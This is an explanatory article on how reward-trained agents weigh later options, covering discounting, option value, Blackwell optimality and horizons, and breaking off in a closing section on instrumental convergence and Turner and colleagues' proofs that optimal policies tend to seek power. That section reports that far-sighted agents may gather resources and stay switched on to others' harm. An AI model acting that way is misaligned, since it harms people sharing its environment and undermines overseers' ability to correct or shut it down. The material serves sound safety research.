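# How reward-maximising learned agents account for the effect of present actions on later options

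## How an agent trained on reward values its later choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to pilot helicopters and play backgammon, Go and video games, and developers now use it to train language models.

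An action can earn an agent reward at once, and it can also change the agent's later options, meaning the actions and outcomes that remain open to it afterwards. A chess program that captures a pawn with its king wins material but gives up the right to castle. Researchers disagree about whether trained agents give such losses too little weight or too much, and about whether that weight should be changed. The standard theory does specify how later options count, and one small example shows most of it.

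### Reward, return and discounting

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

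What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards it collects from now on, usually with later rewards weighted less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, but when γ is near 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as a close one.

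Now the example. An agent must choose between two actions. Action A pays 1 and ends the task. Action B pays 0 and leads to a room with two doors, and one step later the agent opens one of them. One door pays 2 and the other pays 0. The return from A is 1, and the return from B followed by the better door is 0 + 2γ, so B is the better action once γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the comparison is 1.8 against 1; at γ = 0.3 it is 0.6 against 1, and A wins. (*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) opens with a forked path that has the same turning point.)

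Discounting favours earlier rewards, which can stop an agent from postponing a reward for ever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it chooses to collect at cycle k. Waiting one more cycle always raises the reward a little, so an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless life waits for ever and collects nothing. With a discount factor of γ per cycle, waiting another cycle is better only while k² is smaller than 1/(1 − γ). The agent does best to collect at the fourth cycle if γ = 0.9, and at the tenth or eleventh if γ = 0.99.

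### Value functions and the Bellman equation

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. An action's reward is what the agent receives immediately, while its value is the expected return. The state value Vπ(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Vπ(s) is the average of the action values in s, weighted by each action's probability under π. In the example, B has a reward of 0 and, for an agent that will open the better door, a value of 2γ.

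For the best possible policy (the superscript can then go), the state values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Although the equation defines V in terms of V, one can solve it in a task that ends by working backwards from the last state. The room with the doors comes last, and its value is max(2, 0) = 2. The starting state is then worth max(1, 0 + 2γ).

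Later options affect the present choice only through V(s′), the value of the best action available in the next state. Adding a third door that pays 1.5 makes the room worth max(2, 0, 1.5), which is still 2, so the value of B does not change. An agent that maximises return would give up nothing to keep that third door. Removing the door that pays 2 would lower the value of B to 1.5γ, which beats A only if γ exceeds two thirds. When the payoffs are known and the doors are certain to open, the room's value depends only on its best door, however many others there are.

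An agent can therefore also act far-sightedly without look-ahead, which means simulating what would follow from an action before choosing it. If training has produced accurate action values, the agent only needs to compare two stored numbers, 1 and 1.8, and doesn't need any representation of doors.

Using the maximum assumes that the agent will choose the best door when it reaches the room. If it instead opens a door at random, the room with two doors is worth 1, B is worth γ, and A is better at every γ below 1. The third door now matters because it raises the average payoff to about 1.17, which makes B better than A once γ exceeds about 0.86. Learning algorithms differ on this point. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent currently follows, while Q-learning typically estimates the value of the best policy.

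### Uncertain payoffs and option value

Things change if the payoffs behind the doors are uncertain and the agent can look before it chooses. Let each door pay an independent random amount, uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent see all the amounts on entering the room. (No door can now pay more than 1, so let A pay 0.6 to keep the choice a real one.)

The value of the room is the expected value of the largest of n random amounts. The chance that all n fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected maximum is n/(n + 1), which is one half for one door, two thirds for two, three quarters for three and nine tenths for nine. B is worth γ times the room's value. B never beats A with one door, but it does with two if γ exceeds 0.9 and with three if γ exceeds 0.8. Each extra door adds less value than the one before. The second adds 1/6 to the room's value, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20.

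If the agent must commit to a door before looking, extra doors add no value. Each door is worth one half in expectation, so B is worth γ/2 whether there is one door or a hundred. The agent gets the maximum of the doors' expected values, whereas an agent that looks first gets the expected value of the maximum.

Economists know the gap between these two quantities as option value, or quasi-option value. The primary source is Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, who showed that uncertainty about environmental costs will in certain important cases lower the net benefit of an activity, and so call for some restriction of it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in a few lines. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop a tract of land,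 development is irreversible, and the planner learns the true second-period benefits only when that period begins. A planner who preserves the land now can wait for the news and then take the better course, which is worth E[max] in the second period. A planner who overlooks the coming news, and settles both periods today on average figures, values preservation at only max E. The option value of preservation is

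E[max] − max E

and it is never negative, because the maximum is a convex function and Jensen's inequality applies: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For the doors the formula gives n/(n + 1) − 1/2. Taking A corresponds to developing the land. Nothing here depends on a dislike of risk. Fisher separates this notion from an older "option value" in the environmental literature that does rest on risk aversion and can come out negative.

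Keeping options open adds value only when three conditions hold together, according to the OECD: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. If the payoffs behind the doors are certain, the average of the maximum equals the maximum of the averages, which is why the door paying 1.5 was worthless. Without the chance to look, the agent has to choose without knowing the payoffs. And if the agent could take A and then return to try the doors, taking A would delay it but remove no options. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that no action is irreversible. It deals with "ergodic" tasks, which Leike defines as those in which the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps under any policy. Hutter objects that the real world is not like this, and gives the loss of an arm as an example.

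The size of option value also depends on what is uncertain. If all the doors conceal the same random amount, seeing several of them is no better than seeing one. An extra door can add value even when the payoffs are known exactly, as long as something else is uncertain. For example, if the earlier doors paying 2, 0 and 1.5 are each jammed with probability 0.1, which the agent discovers on arrival, the room is worth 1.8 with the first two doors and 1.935 with all three. The third door added nothing when no door could jam, but now the agent can use it when the first is jammed.

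*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that the original economic model assumes information arrives with the passage of time, whatever the planner decides. This assumption fits learning agents badly, because a reinforcement learning agent finds out about payoffs largely by trying things. When actions are the source of information, the general argument for holding back is weaker, since an agent that never commits to anything may never learn what its options are worth. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) adds that some conclusions about option value need modifying when development can be partial rather than all or nothing.

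Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, also averages over unknown payoffs, giving a state's average usefulness across many possible reward functions. Empowerment does not use reward and instead measures, in units of information, how much an agent's actions can influence its future states.

### Effective horizon

Any discount factor γ above 0 gives some weight to every future step, so an agent's effective horizon is a rough figure for how many steps ahead rewards still carry substantial weight. The usual choice is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

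The horizon has other definitions. Hutter calls 1/(1 − γ) the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps that carry half of the total discount weight, about ln 2/ln(1/γ). Leike defines the effective horizon by the fraction of the total weight, ε, that can be left out. Under geometric discounting, this horizon is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is rescaled to the same range, an agent that evaluates a policy only that far ahead misjudges its value by at most ε.

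| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps covering half the weight | Steps covering 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |

Rewards beyond these horizons can still affect the agent's choice. If the payoff of 2 in the original door example came k steps after B instead of one, an agent with γ = 0.9 would still prefer B to A as long as k was 6 or less. With a payoff of 100, it would prefer B at up to 43 steps. A large enough reward can therefore decide the choice of an agent with "a horizon of ten steps" from four times that distance, so it makes little sense to call an agent short-sighted based on γ alone, without considering the size of the rewards.

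Here, "effective horizon" always means the figure based on γ. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term for a different quantity, which is defined for fixed-length tasks without discounting and bounds how much experience an algorithm needs to learn the task.

A short horizon especially reduces option value, because information takes time to gather. Suppose that inspecting two uncertain doors takes the agent one extra step. Inspecting and then choosing yields γ² × 2/3, while opening a door blind yields γ × 1/2, so inspecting is better only if γ exceeds 0.75. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulation. It compared a planner that pursued reward alone with an agent whose objective also credited it for reducing its uncertainty. On two tasks that required several observations, Diagnosis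 and Bandit, the two behaved identically at γ = 0.9, making about six observations on Diagnosis and two on Bandit, and the extra credit brought no advantage at 0.95 either. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on Diagnosis and by 22 on Bandit. On a third task, Tiger, which has only one observation action, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. Three simulated tasks are too few to establish a general threshold, but the sharp change between 0.95 and 0.99 suggests that a seemingly small change in γ can determine whether an agent finds out what its options are worth.

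### The successor representation

A stored value such as 1.8 runs together two different things, namely where the agent will go and what it will receive there. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed a way to keep them apart, the successor representation. For each state s the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state s′ from then on, with later visits discounted:

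M(s, s′) = expected sum of γᵗ over the times t at which the agent is in s′, starting from s

The value of a state s is the sum of the entries M(s, s′), each multiplied by the reward in s′: V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′). The entries satisfy a recursion much like the Bellman equation, so an agent can learn them from experience step by step, as it learns values.

In the first version of the doors, consider an agent that always opens the better door, which pays 2. Visits are counted from the state that each action leads into. For B, the agent stores a weight of 1 on the room, γ on the better door and 0 on the other. The rewards there are 0, 2 and 0, so B's value is 2γ, as before. If the better door's payoff drops to 1, the agent can immediately revalue B at γ by changing that one reward, without changing the stored visits. An agent that had stored only the value 1.8 would have to relearn it through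 further trials.

But suppose the payoff of the other door rises from 0 to 3. The value of B does not change, because the old policy never opened that door and so its stored weight is 0. The successor representation records only which states will follow under the agent's present habits, while the maximum in the Bellman equation is over the states that could follow if the agent chose differently. The representation therefore lets the agent quickly update the value of a path it already follows, but by itself it does not cover the agent's other later options.

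### Three sources of neglect

Suppose an observer sees an agent choose door A in the original task, where door B is better and leads to a payoff of 2. The agent might have chosen A for three quite different reasons.

The training objective may give later steps too little weight, or none. With a discount factor of γ = 0.3, B is worth only 0.6 to the agent, so taking A is correct under the objective it was trained on. A higher γ will change its choice, but more experience will not.

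An agent with a far-sighted objective can still choose badly if it estimates later value poorly. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent opens doors at random early in training. It will value the room at about 1 and B at about 0.9, so it will prefer A. If it then stops taking B, it never visits the room again and never corrects its estimate. Bad estimates can also be a reason to shorten the horizon deliberately. *POMRL* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world estimated from data, and separates the γ used for planning from the higher γ used to judge the results. A longer planning horizon takes in more of the future but lets model errors accumulate further, so with few data the best horizon is a compromise. The best planning γ rises as the agent gets more data.

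An agent may also estimate values correctly but not act on them. Many agents occasionally take a random action to explore. In some training methods, the value estimate serves only as a baseline for judging how well an action turned out, and a separate policy picks actions without using it. Such a system may correctly estimate B's value at 1.8 and still take A. A higher γ or better estimates will not help unless the rule that picks actions also changes.

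The word "myopic" needs the same care, because researchers apply it to both training and agents. Myopic training reinforces actions using only immediate or near-term reward. A myopic agent ignores later consequences when it chooses, however it was trained. The far-sighted learner that gave up on the room too early did not undergo myopic training, but in this task an observer could not tell it from a myopic agent. Myopic training can also produce an agent that acts as if it values later options. For example, an overseer who knows about the doors might give the agent an immediate reward of 1.5 for taking B, because the overseer expects the room to be useful. This is non-myopic approval, a reward given now for an action's expected usefulness later. Training at γ = 0 will then reinforce B, and the agent will learn to keep the doors open even though no reward from behind them has ever affected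 its training.

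## The view that a long enough horizon is sufficient

On one view, an agent with the right reward and a discount factor close enough to 1 already accounts for its later options, because its value function includes what each one is worth. On this view, adding a bonus for keeping options or a penalty for losing them can only distort the agent's choices.

In the example where the agent sees the doors' random payoffs before choosing one, three doors make action B worth 0.525 at γ = 0.7, so the agent does better to take A, which is worth 0.6. If a designer worried about lost options added a bonus of 0.05 to B for each door, B would score 0.675 and the agent would switch to it. The agent would then give up 0.075 of expected return for options that the value function had already counted. Uncertainty doesn't require an extra term either. If the state includes what the agent has observed so far, the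 Bellman equation already accounts for the value an observation adds to later choices.

The argument assumes that the reward is right and that the agent's value estimates are accurate. It also assumes that there is a definite threshold above which the discount factor is "close enough to 1", which a theorem from 1962 confirms for a large class of problems.

### Blackwell optimality

In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), David Blackwell studied systems with finitely many states and actions, and treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones as the discount factor γ approaches 1. He proved that every such system has at least one policy, now called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal for all values of γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1.

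Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the proof. The value of a fixed policy from a given state solves a set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so that value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio. Unless the difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and the two policies can swap rank only at those values. Because there are finitely many states and policies, there is a last swap at some γ below 1, and the ranking never changes beyond it. In the original door example, the only swap is at γ = 0.5, and B is the Blackwell-optimal choice.

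*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of the discount factor γ divides into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal rule. A designer who wants far-sighted behaviour can therefore use any γ in the highest segment and doesn't have to find an exact value. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the point to a finite collection of tasks of limited length. Each task has its own threshold, and any γ above the largest threshold works for all the tasks.

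A Blackwell-optimal policy also earns the highest possible average reward per step over an endless life. But a policy that earns the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal, because the rewards in any finite period do not affect the long-run average. An agent that maximises only this average could waste its first million steps and still achieve the maximum.

Without the finiteness assumption, there may be no single policy that is optimal for every γ near 1. Hutter's agent, for example, can always collect a slightly larger reward by waiting another cycle. It has to count the cycles, so it has infinitely many states, and its best collecting time grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

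Even in a finite problem, the threshold can be very close to 1. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent can either stay where it is and receive a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever ε exceeds γᴴ. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is about 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps and about 0.9954 for a walk of 1,000. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore makes the first walk but not the second, although both lead to a reward per step a hundred times larger than the reward for staying.

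Denis adds that a γ above the threshold may not be enough for an agent whose value estimates are approximate. In the 1,000-step walk with γ = 0.996, staying is worth 2.5 and walking about 4.5, while the state at the far end is worth 250. An error of one per cent of 250 is enough to reverse the choice.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove an upper bound on the threshold for any finite problem, which a designer can calculate beforehand from the number of states and the number of bits needed to write down the rewards and transition probabilities. They also show that any such bound must depend on the rewards and probabilities. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) tightens their bound. But a learning agent usually starts without the rewards and probabilities, so its designer knows from the theorem that a sufficient γ exists, but not what it is.

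### Two forks

Raising γ is not always an improvement, even if a high enough γ is right. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* shows this with two fork environments. In both, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. In the "hazard" fork, the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². In the "trap-jackpot" fork, the right branch leads to a jackpot of 200 four steps later, and its tabulated values follow 200γ⁴.

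| γ | Left branch, both forks | Right branch, hazard | Right branch, jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | 48.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 131.22 |

The jackpot fork behaves as one would expect. The agent goes left at low γ and right at high γ, and the values cross at about 0.47. (The paper's text rounds this to 0.5.)

In the hazard fork, the preferred branch changes twice, at γ of about 0.276 and 0.724. Between those values the agent goes right, because it gives the gain of 50 noticeably more weight than the loss of 50 one step later. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore lowers the agent's total reward from 10 to 0. A longer horizon helps only once γ passes 0.724 and the agent goes left again. Going left is the Blackwell-optimal choice, though a very short-sighted agent makes it only by luck. It is optimal on two separate ranges of γ,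 a pattern that Grand-Clément and Petrik say earlier work had overlooked.

The paper then looked for the best γ in larger tasks, using MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds. Its agents stored a value for every state and action, and each used one of ten discount factors, from 0.5 (a horizon of 2 steps) to 1. In a foraging task with 40 rewards in two clusters, the best horizon was 16 steps when the clusters were tight and 32 when they were spread out. Scarcer rewards also favoured a higher γ. In a task with a goal worth 40 points and lava cells to avoid, horizons from 32 to 512 steps did well. In a third task, with a jackpot of 36 points that vanishes after 2,116 steps and a few small rewards nearby, a horizon of 128 steps did best.

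The undiscounted setting, γ = 1, was not among the best in any of the three, although the main score was undiscounted reward. Because γ = 1 matches that objective exactly, an agent that learned perfectly could not score worse by using it, so the shortfall must come from learning.

The paper's method keeps the undiscounted objective but combines action values learned over shorter horizons. The agent learns a separate table of action values for each discount factor. A small network takes the current state as input and gives each table a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted value. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in predicting undiscounted reward.

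The agent faced the three tasks in sequence, switching every 4,000 episodes, in runs with ten random seeds. Its reward per episode stayed between 36 and 40, comparable to the reward from the best single discount factor for each task. In the third task, it collected the jackpot in every run but collected the remaining 4 points less reliably. In five of those runs, it put most of the weight on discount factors that do worse on their own. The results give limited support so far to the idea that an agent can choose among horizons by itself. The tasks are small, and the agent did not have to detect the switches unaided, because the experimenters reset its exploration at each one and gave it a learning rate they had chosen for the new task.

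### Why a shorter horizon can do better

Practitioners have long shortened horizons to save computation, and they also do it because the agents then perform better. *POMRL* points out that researchers typically train agents on the Atari games with a γ below 1 but score them without any discount.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained the advantage as a form of overfitting. Their agent plans in a model estimated from data, with a discount factor γ lower than the γₑ that defines success in the real environment. The planning loss is the value that the agent forgoes compared with the truly best policy, in the state where the difference is largest. If the agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state, and knows the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

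loss ≤ Rmax (γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the agent takes the best immediate reward in each state, so only one policy qualifies (barring ties). As γ rises, Π grows until it approaches the total number of policies. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses from a much larger set, and is more likely to find a policy that looks excellent only because of errors in the model.

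The first term of the bound is the cost of ignoring later reward, and it vanishes when γ reaches γₑ. The second is the cost of trusting an imperfect model, and it grows steeply with γ. Writing h for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), H for the true horizon 1/(1 − γₑ) and c for the square root, the bound becomes

Rmax (H − h + 2h²c)

If we ignore the slow change in c as Π grows, this is smallest at h = 1/(4c). Since c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the best horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data, so an agent needs a hundred times as many observations to plan ten times as far.

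For a worked case, take 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated Π for random environments of this size as roughly 11eᵞ − 10, which rises gradually from 1 to about 20. The bound on the loss is then:

| Observations of each action in each state | γ = 0 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 |
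|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.1 | **98.3** | 104.9 | 233 | 1,501 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 97.2 | **94.7** | 119 | 475 |
| 100,000 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 91.5 | **83.3** | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 71.9 | **47.5** |

Among these five settings, the best γ, in bold, rises from 0.7 to 0.99 as the data increase. Arumugam and colleagues likewise found that the bound favours the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples.

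The pattern is more reliable than the absolute numbers. No policy in this environment can lose more than 100, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 98.3 rules out very little. Experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and drew 1,000 data sets for each environment at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. The loss usually fell and then rose again as γ increased, and the average best γ stayed well below the true 0.99 at every size. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every environment.

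A limit on computation shortens the useful horizon in the same way as a limit on data, even when the agent's model is accurate. Jiang and colleagues also tested a tree-search planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate search depth scored highest with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

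Defenders of the long horizon have a good reply. In Jiang's analysis γₑ is fixed, so the agent's success still depends on the far future. The lower γ only keeps the planner from exploiting errors in the model, and there are other ways to do that. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 and had the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's errors. The curve of loss against the amount of randomness was nearly a mirror image of the curve for γ. *POMRL* found that data from related tasks improved the model and so allowed a longer planning horizon in the next task. The trade-off limits what an agent with little data can do, but it gives no reason to change the agent's objective.

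### Training on distant goals

More recent work suggests that a long horizon can also affect what an agent learns about the near future. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies agents that are given a goal, such as an arrangement of blocks, and learn from recorded behaviour to reach it. The usual training method takes a recorded action and treats a later state in the same recording as if it had been the goal. The horizon here is the distance between the action and that later state, not the discount on reward.

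To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the test, the experimenters gave every agent a perfect planner that broke each task into nearby subgoals. The agents only had to reach the next subgoal, a fixed number of steps away. Agents that had learned by imitation still did much worse if their training goals had been distant. Reinforcement learning agents showed a smaller drop, whose size depended on the training objective.

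Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how much information a goal carries about the action that led towards it. Suppose a robot has to move three objects into place. A goal one step ahead shows which object the robot picked up first, but the final arrangement does not, because it is the same for all six possible orders. Zhou and colleagues prove that this information can never increase as the goal gets further away. An agent trained mostly on uninformative goals learns to rely on its current state instead, and then gives less weight even to nearby goals. Measurements of how strongly the agents' actions responded to small changes in the goal were consistent with this explanation. So was a further test, in which mixing in unrelated states as goals lowered the performance of every type of agent.

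Reinforcement learning agents also get information from their value estimates, but discounting weakens it as rewards get further away. If a reward of 1 is ten steps away and γ is 0.99, a one-step detour lowers the discounted return by about 0.009. At 500 steps, the same detour lowers it by less than 0.0001, a difference that ordinary estimation error easily hides.

Training on distant outcomes can erode the skills agents need to reach them, but distance alone does not explain the damage. Agents kept much of their performance when training included some distant goals but most were nearby. In the most successful remedy, one agent trained only on nearby goals. A second agent then trained on goals at all distances and was made to respond to changes in its state in the same way as the first. This improved performance greatly, especially on tasks with several objects. The study therefore doesn't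 show that agents should ignore distant outcomes.

### Whether one discount factor is enough

The objections so far concern learning, but Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, questions the objective, arguing that no single constant γ can express every reasonable set of preferences.

His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can start on any path and jump down to the next one, but it can never climb back. Walking the low path forever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Suppose that an agent on the middle path gets 80 if it jumps at once and 70 if it walks one more step first, and that an agent on the high path gets 70 if it goes down at once and 60 if it waits a step.

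With a constant discount factor, these numbers determine the reward for a single step. At γ = 0.9, the reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 for a step along the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 for a step along the high path. Repeated forever, those rewards add up to −20 and −30, as Pitis reports. The designer ranked the high path above the middle one, but its value in the model is lower. Changing γ does not help, because with these values the high path is exactly 10 lower at every γ.

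Pitis then proposes seven conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. One is consistency over time, which requires that the plan an agent prefers before acting is still the one it prefers after taking the first step. Hyperbolic discounting breaks this condition because preferences can reverse as a reward comes nearer. The cliff preferences satisfy all seven. The conditions imply a formula like the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor can vary with the state and action, and can exceed 1 at some steps as long as the weight given to distant rewards eventually fades.

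Pitis also proves a result that weakens this objection to the long-horizon view. For any preferences of this kind, and any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct best policy and the correct values for it. The constant discount causes errors only in ranking suboptimal policies. These errors don't affect an agent that finds the best policy, but they matter for learned agents, which often end up with a worse one.

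The reward in that proof is the full value of an action minus γ times the expected value of the next state. When γ is 0, the reward for each action is its long-run value. If a designer could write down such a reward, the agent would not need to look ahead. The length of the horizon and the content of the reward are therefore partly interchangeable, so it is hard to say that a horizon is long enough without saying how much of the long-run value the reward already includes.

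Pitis also raises the practical worry that values are very sensitive to γ when it is near 1. For example, raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of reward worth over 10% more.

### Look-ahead inside game-playing networks

An agent with a correct value for every state needs no look-ahead, but chess has too many positions for any agent to store a value for each. A network has to estimate values and choose moves in positions that were not in its training data. It could do this from surface patterns alone or by working out what comes next. If reward-based training produced agents that relied only on surface patterns, they would misjudge unfamiliar options however long their horizon.

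Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to pick a move in a single pass. Because the network processes each square of the board separately, they could alter its internal activity on one square at a time. In certain positions, altering the activity on the square of a later move in the best line changed the network's choice of first move far more than altering most other squares did. A simple classifier could also use the network's activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network identified a single best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, later reported evidence that the network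 considers several alternative lines, and signs that it looks up to seven moves ahead in some positions, though the depth varied greatly between positions. Leela learned from games against itself in which its network imitated the results of a search, so its look-ahead may come as much from that search as from reward.

Sokoban gives cleaner evidence about reward. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the puzzle becomes unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on the game by reward alone, without giving it a model of the rules or a search procedure. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*,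 found that a network of this design internally represented, square by square, where it would walk and which way it would push each box. Editing those representations changed the network's behaviour to match.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in another Sokoban network. The network extends candidate routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. Training on reward had therefore produced a network that compares later possibilities before making an irreversible push. However, the game has fixed rules and a clear goal, and the network could train on a vast number of similar puzzles.

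## The view that far-sighted agents keep too many options for themselves

An agent with a long horizon and accurate value estimates chooses well by the standard of its own reward, but people who share its environment may not like the result. Whatever its goal, the agent can often achieve more by gathering resources, keeping alternatives open and staying switched on, all of which can harm other people.

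Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made this argument informally. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that a few intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Critics replied that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied the question in reinforcement learning, where they could prove results. Without assuming any instinct for power, they held the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions were optimal for most reward functions.

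### Swapping rewards between outcomes

The proof rests on a swap of rewards, which the door example can illustrate. Action A leads to one final outcome. Action B leads to the room with two doors, each with its own final outcome, and the agent stays for ever in whichever outcome it reaches. Let γ be so close to 1 that only the final outcome matters, and let the three outcomes pay 2, 1 and 0 per step in some order. There are six possible orders:

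| A pays | Door 1 pays | Door 2 pays | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B |

Swapping A's reward with door 1's turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth, so each order that favoured A becomes one that favours B. No two orders turn into the same one, so at least as many orders favour B as favour A. The last two rows favour B both before and after the swap, so four orders favour B and two favour A.

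The same reasoning works in larger environments if the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of the futures open after another, with some states relabelled. Each policy the agent could follow gives one future, which is the list of discounted state visits that the successor representation would store for that policy. By "most", Turner and colleagues mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways of redistributing its rewards among the states favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one.

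In the paper's example, the agent can enter a dead end, a left room or a right room, and cannot come back. Each room has two spots. In the right room the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left room it can stay only at the near spot, and must step back after moving to the far one. The agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, so going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

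The extra freedom on the right gives that side a strict majority. Suppose the far spot on the left has a reward of 1, its counterpart on the right has a reward of 0.9, and everything else has a reward of 0. A far-sighted agent goes right, because on the left it could collect its reward only every other step. If we swap the two rewards, it still goes right. No reward function makes it go left both before and after the swap.

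None of these agents values options for their own sake. An agent with the rewards in the fourth row takes B to get the reward behind door 1, and it would still take B if door 2 were removed. The tendency to keep options open appears only across many reward functions, because the best outcome is more likely to be in the larger set. The agent also gives up its other options once it reaches its preferred outcome. Turner's early post on the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, compares such agents to consumers, who gain money to spend it.

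### POWER

To compare states directly, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An obvious measure would be the average optimal value of a state, which is the best return available from that state, averaged over many reward functions. They make two corrections to this average and call the result POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

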